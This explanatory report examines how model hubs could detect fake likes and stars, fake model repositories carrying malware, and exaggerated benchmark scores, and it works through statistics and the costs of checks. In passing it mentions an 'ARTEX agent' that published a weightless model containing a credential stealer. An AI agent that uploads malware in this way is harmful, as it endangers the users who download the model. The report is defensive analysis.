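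The age of the accounts would be of limited help. He et al. found that accounts in lockstep groups stay active for about as long as ordinary users who give stars. A campaign that JFrog exposed on 1 December 2026 used both new and old accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), 3,501 Spaces advertised game cheats and linked to 1,559 GitHub repositories. The 1,557 GitHub accounts dated from mid-November and had given one another about 340,000 stars, or roughly 200 per repository. The Spaces belonged to 175 older Hugging Face accounts, most of them created in 2025 and some apparently stolen.

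The operators made little effort to hide their coordination. In the latest wave, they published a repository about every 30 seconds for 11 hours. Antipov (2026) reports in *Новый вредоносный репозиторий каждые 30 секунд* that the first traces date from 25 November and that Hugging Face has since blocked the pages JFrog found.

Once a hub suspects a group of accounts, it can stop counting their likes without telling them, one of the countermeasures He and colleagues suggest. If Hugging Face had ignored likes from the 657 accounts with patterned names, the fake OpenAI release would have had ten likes, probably too few to put it first in a ranking based on likes. Recognising the group within hours is the difficult part, but a hub can use evidence that outsiders lack, such as the IP addresses from which the accounts log in.

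### Sudden popularity as a warning

Popularity can be a reason to suspect a new repository from an unknown publisher, though it normally reassures people. IBM's *3,000 “ghost accounts” on GitHub spreading malware* reports that the high number of stars first alerted Check Point's researchers to the Stargazer Ghost Network. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* describes nine fake installers for AI tools that appeared on 30 November 2026. It lists warning signs including a brand-new account and hundreds of stars with no watchers (users subscribed to a repository's updates). The mismatch is more suspicious than the number of stars, since people who use a tool tend to leave traces other than stars.

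Genuine launches rise just as quickly. According to a post on X collected by Flatnine, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai spent three days in second place on Hugging Face's trending list in June 2026. Like a limit on downloads per day, a rule against sudden popularity would therefore flag most major releases, and restricting it to unknown publishers would still flag honest newcomers.

The hub can't clear an unknown publisher by name, so someone has to review the files. There are few such cases. Even if all 20 models in Lesage's daily record were new every day, reviewers would examine only 20, compared with about 2,500 new uploads. The hub could keep an unfamiliar model off the trending list until the review is complete, while leaving its page online. An honest newcomer would lose a few hours of publicity. In the Open-OSS case, a reviewer would have seen an unverified account using OpenAI's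 model card and telling visitors to run a script that OpenAI's version did not need.

### Fake likes aimed at a rival

As with fake downloads, if a hub punished publishers for fake likes, rivals would have a reason to buy fake likes for them. There seems to be no documented case of this on a model hub, but honest projects on GitHub already receive fake stars they didn't ask for, from accounts trying to look like ordinary users.

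StarScout's two conditions protect popular projects much better than small ones, so the publishers who are easiest to frame also have the least reputation to help them answer the accusation. If an established repository had 5,000 real stars, 200 of them from the current month, a rival would need to add 556 fake stars that month to push the fake share above 10% of the total. A student's project with 40 real stars would meet both conditions after only 51 fake stars.

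Even without sabotage, some repositories would be falsely accused. Hao He and colleagues point out that if StarScout were 99% precise, its list would still include about 180 repositories that had not bought stars. They reported obvious malware to GitHub but did not directly report the other suspects, because public data can't show who paid.

A hub should therefore penalise a publisher only when something links the publisher to the fake accounts, such as shared logins or common code. Mutual engagement is also good evidence. In the game-cheat campaign, the accounts that received stars also gave them, and a rival can't make an honest publisher do that without stealing the account. In all other cases the hub can discount the likes, as with suspicious downloads, and scan the repository, which doesn't harm an honest publisher if the scan finds no problem.

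## Why benchmark scores on model cards often fail to reproduce

Benchmark scores on a model card come from the publisher, who benefits from high numbers, while downloads and likes come from other accounts. Anyone with enough computing power can check a score by running the same test on the same model. But two honest people can test one model and get scores 10 or 20 points apart, so a much lower result often doesn't prove that the publisher exaggerated.

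### Three meanings of reproduction

People use the word "reproduce" for three different checks:

| Check | Who runs the test | What stays the same | What a matching score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The publisher, again | Everything | The score wasn't one lucky run |
| Reproduction | Another party | The model revision, the questions and the test setup | The claim on the card is accurate for that setup |
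| Confirmation | Anyone | Only the ability in question | The model has the ability beyond those particular questions |

A model that memorised a benchmark's questions in training will pass repetition and reproduction but do worse on new questions. A mistyped score on a good model's card will fail reproduction, even though the model will pass confirmation. A hub needs reproduction to check whether a card is accurate, but confirmation matters more to someone choosing a model for real work.

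Reproduction also needs a tolerance, which is the largest gap between the reported and reproduced scores that still counts as a match. The tester should set it before the run, because a tolerance chosen afterwards can make almost any result look like a success or a failure.

### What has to stay the same

An evaluation harness is the software that puts benchmark questions to a model and grades the answers. Its name and version are only part of what another tester needs to know:

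| Detail | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model revision | A later upload may contain different weights or a different chat template |
| Dataset revision | One benchmark name may cover several sets of questions |
| Prompt and chat template | A chat model may answer badly if the text lacks the markers it saw in training |
| Examples shown | Many tests put solved questions before the real one, and their number and choice matter |
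| Harness version | Developers fix errors and change default settings |
| Sampling settings | A low limit on length can cut off an answer before its end |
| Numerical precision | Rounding can tip the balance between two almost equally likely words |
| Tools allowed | A model that can run code or search the web is taking an easier test |
| Grading rule | The software may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format |

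Few model cards give all the settings needed to reproduce a score. Some settings depend on others, so a tester who copies the harness version but uses different serving software can still get different answers.

### Large gaps without dishonesty

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, list 37 cases in which two tools or conventions give different results for comparable work. Of these, 22 concern scores, and the rest concern costs and running times. Some of the largest gaps in scores are:

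| Model | Benchmark | Gap in points | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | MMLU | 14.9 | Grading by letter or by whole answer |
| LLaMA-30B | MMLU | 12.6 | The same |
| Falcon-40B | MMLU | 10.5 | The same |
| Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B | MMLU | up to 24.6 | Prompt template |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU-Pro | about 18.5 | Reasoning before answering, or not |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU-Pro | about 22 | Probably the same, plus a different scale |
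| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 15.6 | The agent software around the model |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have long replaced them, but the causes of the gaps still apply.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions with options A to D. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 with one test harness and 48.8 with another, although the weights were identical. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the test code. Meta's LLaMA team had adapted the code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters. Hugging Face's leaderboard used a harness from the research group EleutherAI, which at the time compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. A model might give the letter B the highest probability but give the long sentence after it a lower probability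 than a short phrase after C. The Berkeley code would then record B, while the EleutherAI harness would record C.

Published accounts differ on where the higher figure came from. Masters and colleagues attribute the 63.7 to the Berkeley code, while *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to HELM, Stanford's evaluation suite. HELM also grades by letter, but it makes the model write the letter out.

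MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU, with ten options per question and many problems that require calculation. Meta let Llama-3.1-70B reason in writing before answering (chain of thought), whereas the leaderboard scored direct answers. According to Codesota's *MMLU-Pro*, written reasoning can raise scores considerably. This difference in method probably accounts for most of the gap for Qwen2.5-72B as well.

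Part of the Qwen gap may be simple arithmetic. The second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard rescaled its scores so that random guessing earned zero:

normalised score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

Guessing on questions with ten options earns 10% on average. The new scale counts that as 0 and keeps a perfect score at 100, so a raw score of 55 becomes 50. This rescaling alone could explain about five points of Qwen's 22-point gap.

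Because of this rescaling, at least one user thought a successful reproduction had failed. In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, the user reported an MMLU-Pro score of 18.61 for Llama-2-7B, while the leaderboard showed 9.57. Putting 18.61 into the formula gives 100 × 8.61 / 90, which rounds to 9.57, the published score.

Grading rules can have an even larger effect. In *Why is there a difference in the evaluation benchmarks*, diegottt asked why a Qwen2.5 model scored 80 on the mathematics benchmark MATH according to its publisher but zero on the leaderboard. Leaderboard staff gave the likely reason in another thread, ChuckMcSneed's *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*: the grader accepted an answer only inside a fixed sentence beginning "Final Answer: The final answer is". The prompt contained examples of this format, but the model didn't follow them,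 so the grader rejected mathematically correct answers. When SandInTheDunes raised the same problem in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, staff replied that Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models had it too.

The leaderboard's rule had a purpose, because following format instructions is useful in itself. But a reader who took the zero as a measure of mathematical ability would have accused the publisher of exaggerating enormously.

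diegottt also listed 45.5 against 9.62 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA has four options, so guessing earns 25% and the leaderboard's 9.62 corresponds to a raw score of 32.2. That reduces the gap from 36 points to 13, which differences in the prompt could easily produce.

Scores on agent tests can vary more, because they also depend on the software around the model. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix 500 real software bugs. GPT-4o's score differed by 15.6 points between SWE-agent, which lets the model explore the code step by step, and Agentless, which leads it through a fixed procedure. A model card may present such a score as a result of the model alone, even though it reflects both the model and the software.

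Agents also crash, run out of time and lose their connections. An agent that solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on the other 20 scores 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if the software drops them. Masters and colleagues examined 50 widely used code repositories for training and testing models and found none that reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped failures without showing how many.

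Researchers regraded stored outputs to isolate the effect of the scoring rule. On MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, the success rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks when the grader changed.

One response is to test every model in the same way. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used the same five examples per subject for all models, and the same prompts for all except Claude. This makes the models easier to compare, but it does not reproduce the scores on their cards, since each publisher may have used a different prompt.

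### Comparing answers one by one

Two runs can get the same total score while answering different questions correctly. Batzner and colleagues built a common format and a public database for evaluation results, which can include the model's answer to every question. To test them, they reran three small models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each answer's score with Stanford's published records.

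That made 42 comparisons, each of one model on one benchmark. In 39 of them, the researchers could match the questions on both sides, though the scores didn't necessarily agree. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, which asks whether two shop listings describe the same product. Each side had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but no question appeared on both sides. HELM draws the questions at random with a fixed seed, which should produce the same selection each time. But a newer version of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, put the rows in a different order before the draw, so the same data files and procedure produced a different set of questions.

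Another discrepancy came from how the software processed the model's answers. On a test of logical reasoning, Pythia scored zero in Stanford's records but slightly above zero in the rerun. The original outputs all started with a line break, and the software was set to cut off each answer at the first line break, so every answer was empty when it was graded. The original run probably used a commercial hosting service, whereas the researchers ran the model on their own machines for the rerun.

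On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. The test uses random sampling, so some disagreement is normal. If a model gets a question right with probability *p* each time, two independent runs agree on it with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The chance that two runs agree on a question is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0.5 when it succeeds half the time. If every question were one of these two types, 92% agreement would mean that 16% of them were the second type. The actual results don't divide so neatly, partly because Stanford had stored one answer per question and the rerun produced five.

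Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, even with settings that should have removed randomness. The researchers suspect the serving software or numerical precision but could not separate the possible causes. A publisher asked a year after release why a score does not reproduce may have no better explanation, even if the original score was honest.

### How little publishers document

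Most published scores lack the information needed to investigate a failed reproduction. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, mainly from the database that Batzner and colleagues created. Only 104 of the 5,079 MMLU-Pro results (2%) included the minimum information needed to reproduce them.

The minimum is very low. For an ordinary test, the record must state the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For an agent, it must also identify the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The signal is a simple product:

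gap = 1 − (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

Each *f* is 1 if the record contains that field and 0 if it doesn't. If any field is empty, the product is 0 and the gap is 1, and the site displays a warning that lists the missing fields.

A record can pass without stating the prompt, random seed, hardware or numerical precision. Nobody reruns the test, so the signal measures documentation, and a score with complete fields may still be false. Even by this low standard, 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric failed.

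Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the required fields on average and developers' records contained none. This may overstate how much developers leave out. The database takes many scores from papers and websites, so a setting that a developer described in a long technical report could be missing from the record because nobody copied it.

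An empty field for a setting such as temperature is about as common as a missing verification badge, so it is an equally weak warning in a risk score. Completed fields aren't much more informative, because anyone can fill them in. EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* advises developers to document these details to raise their signals, which is good advice for honest developers but just as easy for dishonest ones to follow.

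Users who try to reproduce scores have to ask for the missing details. For *When Models Meet Users* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Only 12 concerned benchmarks, and about half of those described trouble reproducing a published result. One user got 66.64 with the OpenCompass harness instead of the reported 68.4. Another scored 20.2 with the image model Fuyu-8B on OKVQA, a set of questions about pictures, and asked for the original test script.

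Older threads show that even the right harness version may not be enough to reproduce a score. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, a user obtained the exact version behind Hugging Face's 2023 leaderboard but measured 35.6% for LLaMA-7B on MMLU, where the leaderboard had shown 38.3%. In *Score gap in arc challenge*, the developers of a model from the company Upstage measured 65.19 on ARC, a science test, but the leaderboard showed only 58.3.

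Complaints like these are a poor way to find dishonest publishers, because an unknown publisher can post an inflated score that nobody ever tries to reproduce. Liu and colleagues included only models with at least 50 threads, since less popular ones rarely have enough discussion to study.

### How much a rerun varies by chance

Even with an identical setup, a model that samples its answers at random can get a different score each time it is tested. The variation depends on the number of questions and on how many of them the model answers correctly in some runs but not others.

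Suppose that a fifth of the questions are coin flips for the model and that it always gets each of the others right or always gets it wrong. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, has 198 questions. The expected difference between two single runs follows in four steps:

1. About 40 questions are coin flips, and the other 158 add nothing to the difference.
2. On each coin flip, the two runs disagree half the time, which contributes a variance of 0.5. The total variance is about 20.
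3. The standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 questions, which is 2.25 percentage points.
4. About 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard deviations, or 4.4 points either way.

In general, for *n* questions of which a share *f* are coin flips:

95% range = ±1.96 × √(*f* / 2*n*)

For the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, the range is only 0.6 points. Averaging several runs narrows it further:

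| Comparison | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One run against one run | ±4.4 | ±0.6 |
| Average of ten runs against one run | ±3.3 | ±0.4 |
| Average of ten runs against average of ten | ±1.4 | ±0.2 |

The one-fifth share is an assumption, but it is close to the 16% that the WikiFact reruns imply. If only 5% of the questions were coin flips, every range in the table would halve. A tester can estimate the share for a particular model by running the test twice and counting the questions whose results differ.

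Whether a gap is likely to be noise therefore depends on the size of the benchmark. The OpenCompass user's result was 1.8 points below the published score, which would be unremarkable on a test the size of GPQA Diamond. If the test were the size of MMLU-Pro, the gap would be three times the 95% range, and the user would have reason to look for a difference in the setup.

Noise also lets a publisher exaggerate a score without inventing anything. If a publisher runs GPQA Diamond ten times and reports only the best result, the score will be about 2.4 points above the model's average. A single rerun can't expose this, because two honest runs can easily differ by that much. Reporting the best of ten runs on MMLU-Pro adds only about 0.3 points.

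Checking a score with new questions is even noisier, because one set may happen to suit the model better than another. If a model's true success rate is 70%, its scores on two sets of 198 equally difficult questions can easily differ by up to nine points. A drop of that size on a new test is therefore not enough to show that the model had memorised the old one.

### What a failed reproduction says about the publisher

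Organisations that test the same model on the same benchmark often report different scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases with scores from more than one organisation on the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a test marked out of 100. For one Llama 3.2 model, Hugging Face reported 20.9% on MMLU-Pro and the evaluation group Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Neither had developed the model, so neither had a developer's motive to inflate its score.

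If honest publishers' scores disagree with outsiders' scores about half the time, disagreement is at most 1.9 times as likely for an exaggerated score as for an honest one. The 1.9 is rough, because the 181 cases aren't a random sample and some may include exaggerated scores. Even so, a hub that marked publishers down for every five-point gap would mostly punish them for differences in setup.

The evidence is much stronger when the tester uses the publisher's exact setup. Under the noise assumptions above, an honest GPQA Diamond score will exceed the rerun score by more than 4.4 points only 2.5% of the time. A score inflated by five points will do so about 60% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of 24. On MMLU-Pro, a rerun would detect five points of inflation almost every time.

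Few publishers describe their setup well enough for such a test, so a tester often has to infer the cause from the pattern of gaps between published and reproduced scores. Carelessness tends to produce errors in both directions, including published scores that are too low. It is also a likelier cause than deliberate inflation if a gap disappears when the tester corrects one setting, such as the chat template. The same is true if a compressed model's card repeats the original model's scores to the last digit, because the publisher probably copied the table without testing the compressed version. The copied scores are misleading, but anyone who compares the two cards can spot them.

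Exaggeration is more plausible if the published scores are higher than the tester's on many benchmarks, even when the tester runs the publisher's own script. Using that script matters because a tester who forgets the chat template may get low scores on every benchmark. Unequal comparisons are another warning sign. A publisher might let its own model reason in writing and use tools, but quote rivals' scores from tests that allowed neither. The ranking would then be false even if every score in the table were reproducible.

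The publisher's response to questions can help too. An honest publisher who has lost the original settings can still rerun the test and correct the card. It is more suspicious if the publisher refuses to do either, or gives a new explanation each time somebody disproves the last one, though a publisher who never replies may just be a student who has moved on to another project.

The best evidence is the record of the original run. Masters and colleagues propose that developers publish a "rollout card" containing the model's outputs and actions, the rule used to score them, and a list of everything the score left out. Other people could then regrade the outputs without paying for a new run, which would have settled the dispute over Qwen's mathematics score in minutes. A dishonest publisher could invent the outputs or take them from a stronger model, but a tester can check for this by rerunning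 a small random sample of the questions and seeing whether the published model gives similar answers.

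## How a hub could check benchmark claims

A hub is better placed than its users to check a benchmark score because it holds the model's files, sees every change to them and can run the test on its own machines. Hugging Face has begun to use these advantages but still leaves most scores unchecked.

### Scores in structured files

In February 2026, Hugging Face began storing benchmark scores in structured files inside each model's repository. The hub shows the scores on the model's page and gathers them into a leaderboard on the benchmark's page. In its launch announcement, *Community Evals* (2026), the company complained that papers, model cards and testing platforms reported different scores for the same models.

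Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists the fields in each file:

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Yes | A dataset that the hub recognises as a benchmark |
| Task | Yes | Which of the benchmark's tests the score is for |
| Value | Yes | The score |
| Dataset revision | No | The hash of the exact set of questions |
| Verification token | No | Cryptographic proof of a run that others can audit |
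| Date | No | When the test took place (by default, when the file arrived) |
| Source | No | A link to logs or a paper |
| Notes | No | Details of the setup, such as "no-tools" |

A publisher can therefore report a score as a bare number, and its scale can vary, since the documentation includes example scores of 20.90 and 0.412. No field records how many times the publisher ran the test or which revision of the model they tested. The repository's history shows which weights were there when the score was added, but the score stays on the page if the publisher later replaces those weights.

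The benchmark's own file can specify other settings. The file for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, gives the prompt and names OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader. This removes some of the differences that make honestly reported scores disagree, but nobody could repeat the grading exactly if OpenAI withdrew o3-mini.

### What the badges mean

A score can carry up to four badges. "Leaderboard" links to the benchmark, and "source" links to logs or another outside page. "Community" marks a score proposed through a pull request (a suggested change) that the publisher hasn't yet accepted. Only the "verified" badge depends on how the test was run. It requires a valid token from a run on Hugging Face Jobs, the company's computing service, with Inspect, an open-source evaluation harness from the UK AI Security Institute.

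The verified badge is evidence that an auditable run produced the score, but a second run could still produce a different score. The launch announcement therefore overstates the badge by presenting it as proof that a result can be reproduced. Some scores also seem unable to earn the badge, because each benchmark uses exactly one framework, and the benchmark for the 2026 AIME mathematics exam uses MathArena instead of Inspect.

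The word "verified" is also used for other kinds of checks. According to EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, the group behind Evaluation Cards gives a checkmark to results submitted through an organisation's own Hugging Face account. The checkmark shows who submitted the result, not that anyone reran the test. A verified organisation, as described earlier, has only proved its link to a web domain.

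Anyone can propose a score for any model by pull request, but the publisher can remove the score from the page by closing the request. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* confirms that publishers can also hide results. Publishers need some control over scores, because otherwise a rival could post invented low ones. But a publisher who exaggerates can use the same control to remove an accurate correction. A fairer rule would let publishers remove unverified community scores but not verified ones, to which they could only reply.

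The hub could also flag conflicting scores automatically. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that compares each new score with those already on the model's page or in open pull requests, and flags any conflict. Showing both scores side by side would help readers more than letting the publisher choose one.

The system is still small. Hugging Face promised a shortlist of four benchmarks in its launch announcement, and OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* covered 11 by March. Hugging Face must approve new benchmarks, and in August the creator of a medical-imaging test was still requesting approval on the company's forum (*Add haifan-gong/CTGroundBench to the Benchmark allow-list*). The company doesn't seem to publish the number of verified results, and until it does, a missing badge should not count against a publisher.

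### The leaderboard that reran everything

Hugging Face used to run the tests itself. It opened the Open LLM Leaderboard in spring 2023, when publishers were releasing new open models every week with scores they had measured in different ways. A user submitted a model's address, and Hugging Face tested the model with the same harness, questions and settings as all the others, using spare capacity on its research cluster. It asked for weights in the Safetensors format and generally turned away models that needed custom code, which made it harder to attack the test machines through a submission.

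Central testing made the scores comparable but also gave publishers a fixed target. Some models had trained on the test questions or on very similar data, and the best models were nearing the maximum on several tests. Hugging Face replaced all six tests with harder ones in June 2024. It closed the leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models, because the tests were again becoming obsolete and staff worried that the ranking encouraged developers to optimise for the wrong things.

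The leaderboard closed for reasons other than any failure of reruns to check publishers' claims, but its capacity was modest. It evaluated 13,000 models in just under two years, or about 19 a day, and the hub now receives roughly 2,500 new ones daily.

### MTEB's move away from model cards

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Its leaderboard used to copy scores automatically from model cards. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes how the maintainers replaced this with a central repository of results. Each submission now needs a reference implementation, which is code that runs the model as its publisher intended, and a record of the model, data and software versions. Maintainers and other users can question a result before it enters the repository.

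When the maintainers tried to reproduce the old scores, they found that many models needed special treatment:

- Some expect a prefix such as "query:" before the text.
- Some use a different prompt for each type of task.
- Some want the prompt on both the search query and the documents, others only on the query.
- Some skip normalisation, a step that gives all the lists of numbers the same length in the geometric sense.
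- Some need an extra setting that selects an adapter for the task.
- Some process the text in several stages.

In a first rerun, BGE, a popular family of embedding models, scored well below its published results. The maintainers could reproduce those results once their software supported prefixes. A hub relying on the first rerun would have wrongly accused the publisher of exaggeration.

A hub should let publishers supply the code that runs their model, even though that code can contain malware. The hub can run it safely only on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials. Closed models run on a company's servers, so testers have to trust that the company always serves the same model.

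### Five checks in order of cost

A hub can avoid most reruns by starting with cheap checks and stopping when a model fails one:

| Check | What the hub does | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a model to load? | Reads the file list and the start of each weight file | Repositories without weights |
| 2. Do the weights match the card? | Compares size, architecture and hashes | Mislabelled models and hidden extra data |
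| 3. Is the setup documented? | Reads the results file and the benchmark's settings | Scores that nobody can test fairly |
| 4. Does a random sample agree? | Runs about 100 questions | Large exaggerations |
| 5. Does a full rerun agree? | Runs the whole benchmark on an isolated machine | Smaller exaggerations |

The first check is whether a repository presented as a model contains weights, which a hub can confirm without running anything in the repository. Safetensors and GGUF files both begin with a table of the model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its weights, so a program can read the table and confirm that the blocks are there. The repository qwen2-tiny would have failed this check, as would the weightless model that the ARTEX agent published in November. Hugging Face's scanners had missed both. Antipov explains that the scanners applied to qwen2-tiny looked for known malware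 and dangerous file formats, and did not recognise what its Python code did. Checking for weights requires no knowledge of malware. Honest publishers also upload repositories without weights, such as tokenizers, but they don't usually present them as working models.

For the second check, the expected size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 14 GB. The ARTEX agent's first upload, supposedly a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, should have had at least 2 GB of weights, but ThreatRoundup reports that its files were a credential stealer. The hub can also compare the model's layers with those of the named parent model.

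Measuring to the exact byte would have exposed Mir2k's trojans. As Düzgün explains, the table in a GGUF file determines where the model's data must end:

expected end = start of the data section + end of the farthest tensor

Both trojans were stored after that point, one as a plain Windows program followed by about half a megabyte of filler and the other as a compressed copy. Compression hid the program from scanners that look for familiar patterns, but comparing lengths would still reveal it. The standard Safetensors loader already refuses files with extra data after that point.

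The third check is whether the publisher has given enough detail for a fair rerun. If the publisher hasn't stated the prompt, the answer length or whether the model used tools, the hub should ask for the missing settings or label the score as untestable. It shouldn't guess the settings and then blame the publisher if the rerun gives a different score.

### How many questions a sample needs

Suppose that a model card claims 80% on a benchmark but the model's real score is 70%. The hub picks *n* questions at random and runs them in the publisher's setup. It wants to flag no more than 5% of honest models and to catch at least 80% of models whose scores are ten points too high. The number of questions it needs is approximately

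*n* = [1.645 √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 √(*q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* is the claimed score and *q* the real one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% limits. The calculation is:

1. For the claimed score, √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.400, and multiplying by 1.645 gives 0.658.
2. For the real score, √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458, and multiplying by 0.842 gives 0.386.
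3. The sum is 1.044, and its square is 1.09.
4. Dividing by 0.1² = 0.01 gives 109 questions.

The model fails if it answers 80 or fewer of the 109 correctly. Smaller exaggerations and stricter limits require many more questions:

| Exaggeration | 5% false alarms, 80% caught | 1% false alarms, 90% caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 29 | 61 |
| 10 points | 109 | 231 |
| 5 points | 419 | 883 |

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so for a five-point exaggeration there the hub would have to run the whole test, probably several times.

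The hub could use a much smaller sample if the publisher released the model's result on every question, because it could then rerun only questions marked correct. This example again assumes that a fifth of the benchmark questions are coin flips for the model. If its score of 80% was reported honestly, the model will fail about 6% of the questions marked correct on a rerun. If the publisher has falsely marked another tenth of the benchmark as correct, the model will fail about 19%. About 35 questions are enough to tell these rates apart with the same 5% and 80% limits.

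The hub must choose the questions itself, after the publisher has committed to a specific revision of the model. Otherwise the publisher could prepare the model for those questions.

### What the checks cost

The EvalEval Coalition had collected about 229,000 results by June 2026 and estimated that rerunning them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is an average of about 40 cents to $4 per result, though many of the models are small and many of the tests are short.

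Models that reason at length cost more. As an illustration, suppose that a data-centre GPU rents for $3 an hour and that the model writes 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, at 5,000 tokens a second across many questions at once. A small model runs on one GPU and takes five minutes to load. A very large model needs eight GPUs and half an hour. On MMLU-Pro, with its 12,032 questions, the costs would be:

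| Model | Sample of 109 questions | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Small, one GPU | $0.40 | $16 |
| Very large, eight GPUs | $13 | $140 |

Most of the machine time for a sample goes to loading the model, so a hub should run samples from several benchmarks while the model is in memory. Agent tests can take far longer, because each task may need its own software environment and hundreds of steps.

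At these prices, a full MMLU-Pro rerun for 2,500 small models a day would cost $40,000 a day, while samples would cost $1,000. The hub can combine the two by rerunning the full benchmark only for models that the sample flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 small models have scores exaggerated by ten points. Sampling flags 40 of them, along with about 48 models whose scores aren't exaggerated. Sampling all 1,000 models and fully rerunning these 88 costs about $1,800, compared with $16,000 for fully rerunning all 1,000. This method misses ten exaggerated scores. Most of the models flagged by sampling don't have exaggerated scores, so the hub shouldn't publish a sample's result as an accusation.

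### Reflection 70B

A 2024 dispute shows which of these checks matter when a publisher defends a score. On 5 September, Matt Shumer, head of the writing-software company HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. He described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B trained to notice and correct its own mistakes, using data from Glaive, a start-up run by Sahil Chaudhary. The claimed scores included 89.9% on MMLU, 79.7% on MATH and 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

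Within days, outsiders got much lower results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that the model did no better on MMLU than the older Llama 3 70B and worse than Llama 3.1, which it was supposed to improve on. Users who compared the weights with Meta's reported that the model looked like a modified Llama 3. Shumer blamed a faulty upload, but replacement files did not resolve the dispute. Artificial Analysis then tested a private hosted version but could not confirm which model was answering. The results were better but still below the original claims. Some users found signs that a hosted version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied.

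Shumer apologised on 10 September for getting ahead of himself. In early October, Chaudhary published an account of what had happened, along with the test code and new scores. MMLU was slightly higher than first claimed, at 90.9%, but MATH had fallen to 70.8% and GSM8K to 95.2%. Chaudhary attributed the two drops to a bug in the original test code. The developers had still produced the new scores themselves, although other people could now run the same code. Nobody has shown conclusively whether the original claims came from deceit or carelessness.

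The repository held a real model of about the right size, so it would have passed the first check. The second check, comparing the weights with the stated parent, could have flagged a problem. By the formula above, a random sample of about 140 questions would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one on MATH. A hub that tested only the files in the repository would also have avoided the argument about the hosted version, because users who download a model get only those files.

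### How a reproducible score can mislead

Even if a full rerun matches the card, the score may be misleading. The most common reason is contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions. Hugging Face acknowledged when it launched Community Evals that they would not stop this.

A hub can search the training data for benchmark questions only if the publisher releases that data, which few do. Testers can instead write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, and some models scored up to eight points lower on them. The new questions must be as difficult as the old ones and numerous, since even with 1,000 in each set, chance can produce a gap of about four points. A hub can keep its new questions secret by running the models on its own isolated machines, but outsiders then have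 to trust that the questions are fair.

Training on similar data is harder to judge, because it can be a legitimate way to make a model better. Chung and colleagues measure it with a "zero-shot score":

*z* = 1 − (benchmark datasets used in training / all datasets in the benchmark)

The MTEB leaderboard scores a model by the share of a benchmark's datasets it did not train on, so a model that trained on two of 40 datasets scores 0.95. At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 1 or with unknown training data. Users objected that this hid good models whose publishers had disclosed their training data, while models whose publishers disclosed nothing stayed listed. The maintainers then changed the leaderboard to show this information without excluding those models. Any risk score that deducts points when a publisher admits to training on benchmark data has the same flaw as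 the original display.

A publisher can also run a test many times and submit the best result. The verified badge doesn't obviously prevent this, since every run could be genuine and auditable. The hub can show the average of all a model's runs on its own machines. It can't see tests that the publisher ran elsewhere to pick the version with the luckiest score, but a rerun on fresh questions should remove most of that advantage.

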